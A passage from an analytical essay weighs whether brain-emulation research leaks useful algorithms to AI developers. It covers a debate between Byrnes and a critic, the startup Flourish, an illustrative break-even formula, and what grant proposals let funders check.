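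They disagree because their strategies differ. The critic mainly wants to delay general AI for as long as possible, and so gives heavy weight to any leak. Byrnes doubts that anyone can delay it forever and wants to make progress on controlling it in the meantime, so he will accept a small leak in exchange for useful knowledge.

Other commenters defend emulation itself. One points out that its progress is unusually easy to check. Researchers would start with flies and move on to mice and small primates, and ordinary scientists could compare the model with the animal at each stage. By contrast, nobody may be able to tell whether an alignment method works until it fails, and a programme to raise human intelligence would take years to produce its first results. The same commenter is confident that an emulated mouse would never become a runaway superintelligence, however long it ran.

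That may be true, but it doesn't answer the critic, who fears what someone else would build from the mouse emulation. Every animal emulated as a convenient test also gives others a partial emulation to build from. The checkable steps do help in another way, because a funder can stop paying after a bad result instead of committing to the whole route at the start.

The same commenter argues that AI companies are improving their systems quickly without brain data, so a leak from neuroscience will hardly matter if AI research continues. If governments ban that research, the commenter adds, nobody will be able to use the leak. The critic replies that an emulation is worth building only if it can do something that AI can't, so its parts should interest AI companies too. The critic also argues that a ban would be hard to enforce against small groups with new ideas, so a legal programme for discovering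 the brain's algorithms would be an obvious way around it.

Eth proposes funding nanoscale probes to favour emulation over neuromorphic AI. Much of the brain's information processing happens inside structures smaller than a cell, and he thinks emulation is unlikely without probes that can measure it. Neuromorphic AI needs the probes less because it could make do with general principles of how the brain works.

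The current bottleneck supports his view, because emulation projects lack recordings more than maps. But a probe that followed thousands of synapses for weeks would also show how they change with experience, which a developer would want to know in order to copy the brain's learning algorithm. The benefit therefore depends on what the probes record and who receives the data.

### What AI has taken from neuroscience so far

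If ideas flow easily from brain research to AI, there should be examples, and *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) lists several. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel mapped how the visual cortex processes images in stages, and Kunihiko Fukushima and later Yann LeCun turned that arrangement into convolutional networks. Wolfram Schultz discovered the reward signal of dopamine neurons, which matches a quantity that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto used in a learning algorithm. Attention, the central mechanism of today's language models, supposedly follows the brain's principle of devoting its limited resources to relevant inputs.

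Only the first is a clear case of transfer. *NeuroAI and Beyond* notes that Sutton and Barto had formalised their signal independently. They drew on psychologists' studies of animal learning, but their algorithm came before the dopamine findings, which confirmed an idea already present in AI. The link to attention is looser still. Engineers developed the mechanism to help translation programs find the relevant words in a sentence, and didn't need a map of any circuit.

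AI has drawn on neuroscience in the past. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* describes the idea of changeable synapses as central to the development of modern neural networks, but researchers knew this general principle long before anyone could map a brain. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* argues, by contrast, that AI advances at the pace of computing hardware while neuroscience moves slowly, and that digital computers allow mathematical operations that biological networks can't easily perform.

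Recently, AI has mostly helped neuroscience rather than the reverse. AI traces neurons in microscope images and writes programs that predict their activity. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) introduces an interview with David Sussillo, a neuroscientist who has worked at Google Brain and Meta, and says the two fields have diverged. It predicts that AI will help neuroscience in the short term and leaves open whether neuroscience still has insights to offer AI in the long term.

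The critic also expects few transfers to AI so far, because neuroscientists have extracted little, and predicts that transfers will begin when they succeed. The record therefore can't settle the dispute, but it does count against the stronger claim that any detailed brain data will soon improve AI. A map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and complete maps of the fly's brain are public, yet neither the mouse nor the fly data has obviously contributed to the leading AI models.

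### Flourish and the search for a "core algorithm"

The best evidence for the critic's third step is Flourish, a company that wants to make the transfer on purpose. Its founders, former Amazon executive Rob Williams and neuroscientist Thomas Reardon, want to discover the brain's "core algorithm" and use it to build much more efficient AI, according to Chowdhry in *Flourish*. The company raised $500 million in 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to Deutscher (2026) in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*. Bezos supplied about a fifth of the money, and the other investors include Alphabet's venture arm.

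Flourish plans to run its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes, where it will study cortical columns, among other things. These are repeated groups of neurons that many researchers believe play a key part in processing information. The company says that a graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain to process information, and it hopes to cut that figure by more than a factor of ten. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. It wants to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices before then.

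A full emulation would also need continuous learning, so Flourish is looking for some of the same knowledge as an emulation project. But it doesn't need a person's memories or innate drives. If it succeeds, it will have produced neuromorphic AI intentionally.

The company is also an example of the movement of people and ideas that the critic warns about. Simplify's *Flourish AI*, a page on a jobs site, relays an investor's statement that the idea came from MICrONS, the programme behind the map of mouse visual cortex. Jacob Vogelstein led MICrONS and later co-founded Catalio, a fund that invested in Flourish, and his brother Joshua co-founded Flourish. However, the source is weak, and the investor has an interest in the company.

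American intelligence agencies set up MICrONS to improve machine learning, as its full name, Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks, shows, so it isn't an example of an emulation project that turned to AI. Flourish's funding shows that investors would pay for the brain's algorithms, but it doesn't show that anyone has found a useful one.

The case against other projects is also weaker if Flourish is going to look for the learning algorithm anyway, because an emulation project that finds it a year after Flourish does little additional harm. The critic concedes a similar point, that it might make sense to race to finish an emulation once another group has worked out the dangerous algorithms but not yet built dangerous AI.

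### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation helps to show where the two sides differ. Let *p* be the chance that a project succeeds completely, *V* the value of success, and *H* the harm done if it stops partway. Let *a* be the share of that harm that wouldn't have happened without the project. The expected value is

*pV − (1 − p)aH*

and it is zero when

*p = aH / (V + aH)*

Suppose success is worth +100 and stopping partway is worth −20. If all the harm is additional (*a* = 1), the project breaks even when its probability of success is 20/120, or about 17 percent. If only a quarter of the harm is additional, it falls to 5 and the break-even probability falls to 5/105, or about 5 percent. These figures are invented, and only their ratio affects the result.

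The formula assumes that every failure does harm, but many projects fail before producing anything useful. Let *s* be the chance of success and *m* the chance of stopping at a dangerous halfway point, and assume all other failures are harmless. The project then breaks even when *s/m = aH/V*, which is one in five if all the harm is additional. With a 3 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of a dangerous halfway result, the expected value is 3 − 2 = +1. A project with the same chance of success but a 60 percent chance of a dangerous halfway result has an expected value of 3 − 12 = −9, so a funder who looks only at the chance of success can't tell the two apart.

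Timing also matters, because an emulation that arrives after superhuman AI can't do much to make the AI's arrival safer. If there is one chance in five that a finished emulation would come early enough, *V* falls from 100 to 20, and the first formula gives break-even points of 50 percent and 20 percent. Byrnes once guessed that emulation was about a century away and wouldn't rule out brain-inspired AI within 20 or 30 years. Schons thinks a human brain will probably run on a computer within a few decades. Timing matters less to supporters who want emulations for medicine or to revive preserved brains.

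The participants disagree about nearly every input:

| Input | The critic | Those who replied |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing | Very low, with many places to get stuck | Higher for one commenter, since animal tests reveal mistakes early; very low for Byrnes |
| Harm of stopping partway | Large, because others can train whatever exists | Small for connectomes, in Byrnes's view |
| Share of harm that is additional | Large, especially during a ban on AI research | Close to zero if AI companies are advancing anyway |
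| Value of success | Very large, despite the risk that power corrupts the emulation | Lower for one commenter, who expects enhanced emulations to dominate everyone else |
| Value of by-products | Doubtful | High for Byrnes, if they explain the innate drives |

The last input, the data's value to safety researchers, isn't in the formula, and it can reverse the answer. If stopping partway does 5 points of additional harm but the data are worth 8 points to safety researchers, the project is worthwhile even with no chance of producing an emulation. Byrnes makes roughly this case for connectomes.

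The additional share may be the hardest to estimate because it depends on what everyone else does. It falls when companies such as Flourish pursue the same knowledge. It would rise under a strict international pause on AI, since an emulation project might then be one of the few places still doing such research. Supporters of both a pause and a large emulation programme should therefore use the higher break-even point.

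### What a funder can check

The critic's objection about used cars applies to any funder who has to rely on a project's stated intentions. Some features visible in a grant proposal bear directly on the inputs above.

The first is what the project will measure. A static map of the hypothalamus and brainstem mostly gives information about drives, while recordings of the cortex as an animal learns give information about how to build a capable learner. This is easy to check because a proposal has to name its brain regions and instruments. Whole-brain maps are harder to classify because they contain both kinds of information. They may also become much cheaper. Schons reports that mapping the mouse connectome was estimated in 2023 to cost at least $7 billion, mostly for human proofreading, and that newer methods could reduce this to about $100 million. Flourish raised enough to pay for about five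 maps at that price.

A proposal should include separate publication plans for data, trained models and fitting software. Safety researchers can use an open map of the circuits behind affection, but they have less need for a trained model of learning in the cortex or the software used to fit it. A funder can write limits on publication into a contract, but should also ask how bad it would be if everything leaked, since the contract won't stop staff from changing jobs.

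Another consideration is whether the project targets learning rules, which its milestones usually show. A project that promises a model able to form new memories or acquire skills has to find the brain's learning rule or invent a substitute, and either could interest an AI company. The word "emulation" in a project's title doesn't settle this, because definitions differ on whether an emulation must learn. Schons thinks it must, and presents technology coupling as a benefit, hoping that emulations will reveal nature's computational solutions so that people can use them elsewhere.

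A proposal to map the mouse hypothalamus and publish the map, without studying learning, does well on all three counts. A proposal to record the cortex during training, fit a learning rule and release the code does badly, even if its stated purpose is to preserve human minds. A static map of a whole mouse brain falls between the two. Byrnes would probably fund it for what it reveals about drives, while the critic would probably refuse because the map includes the cortex.
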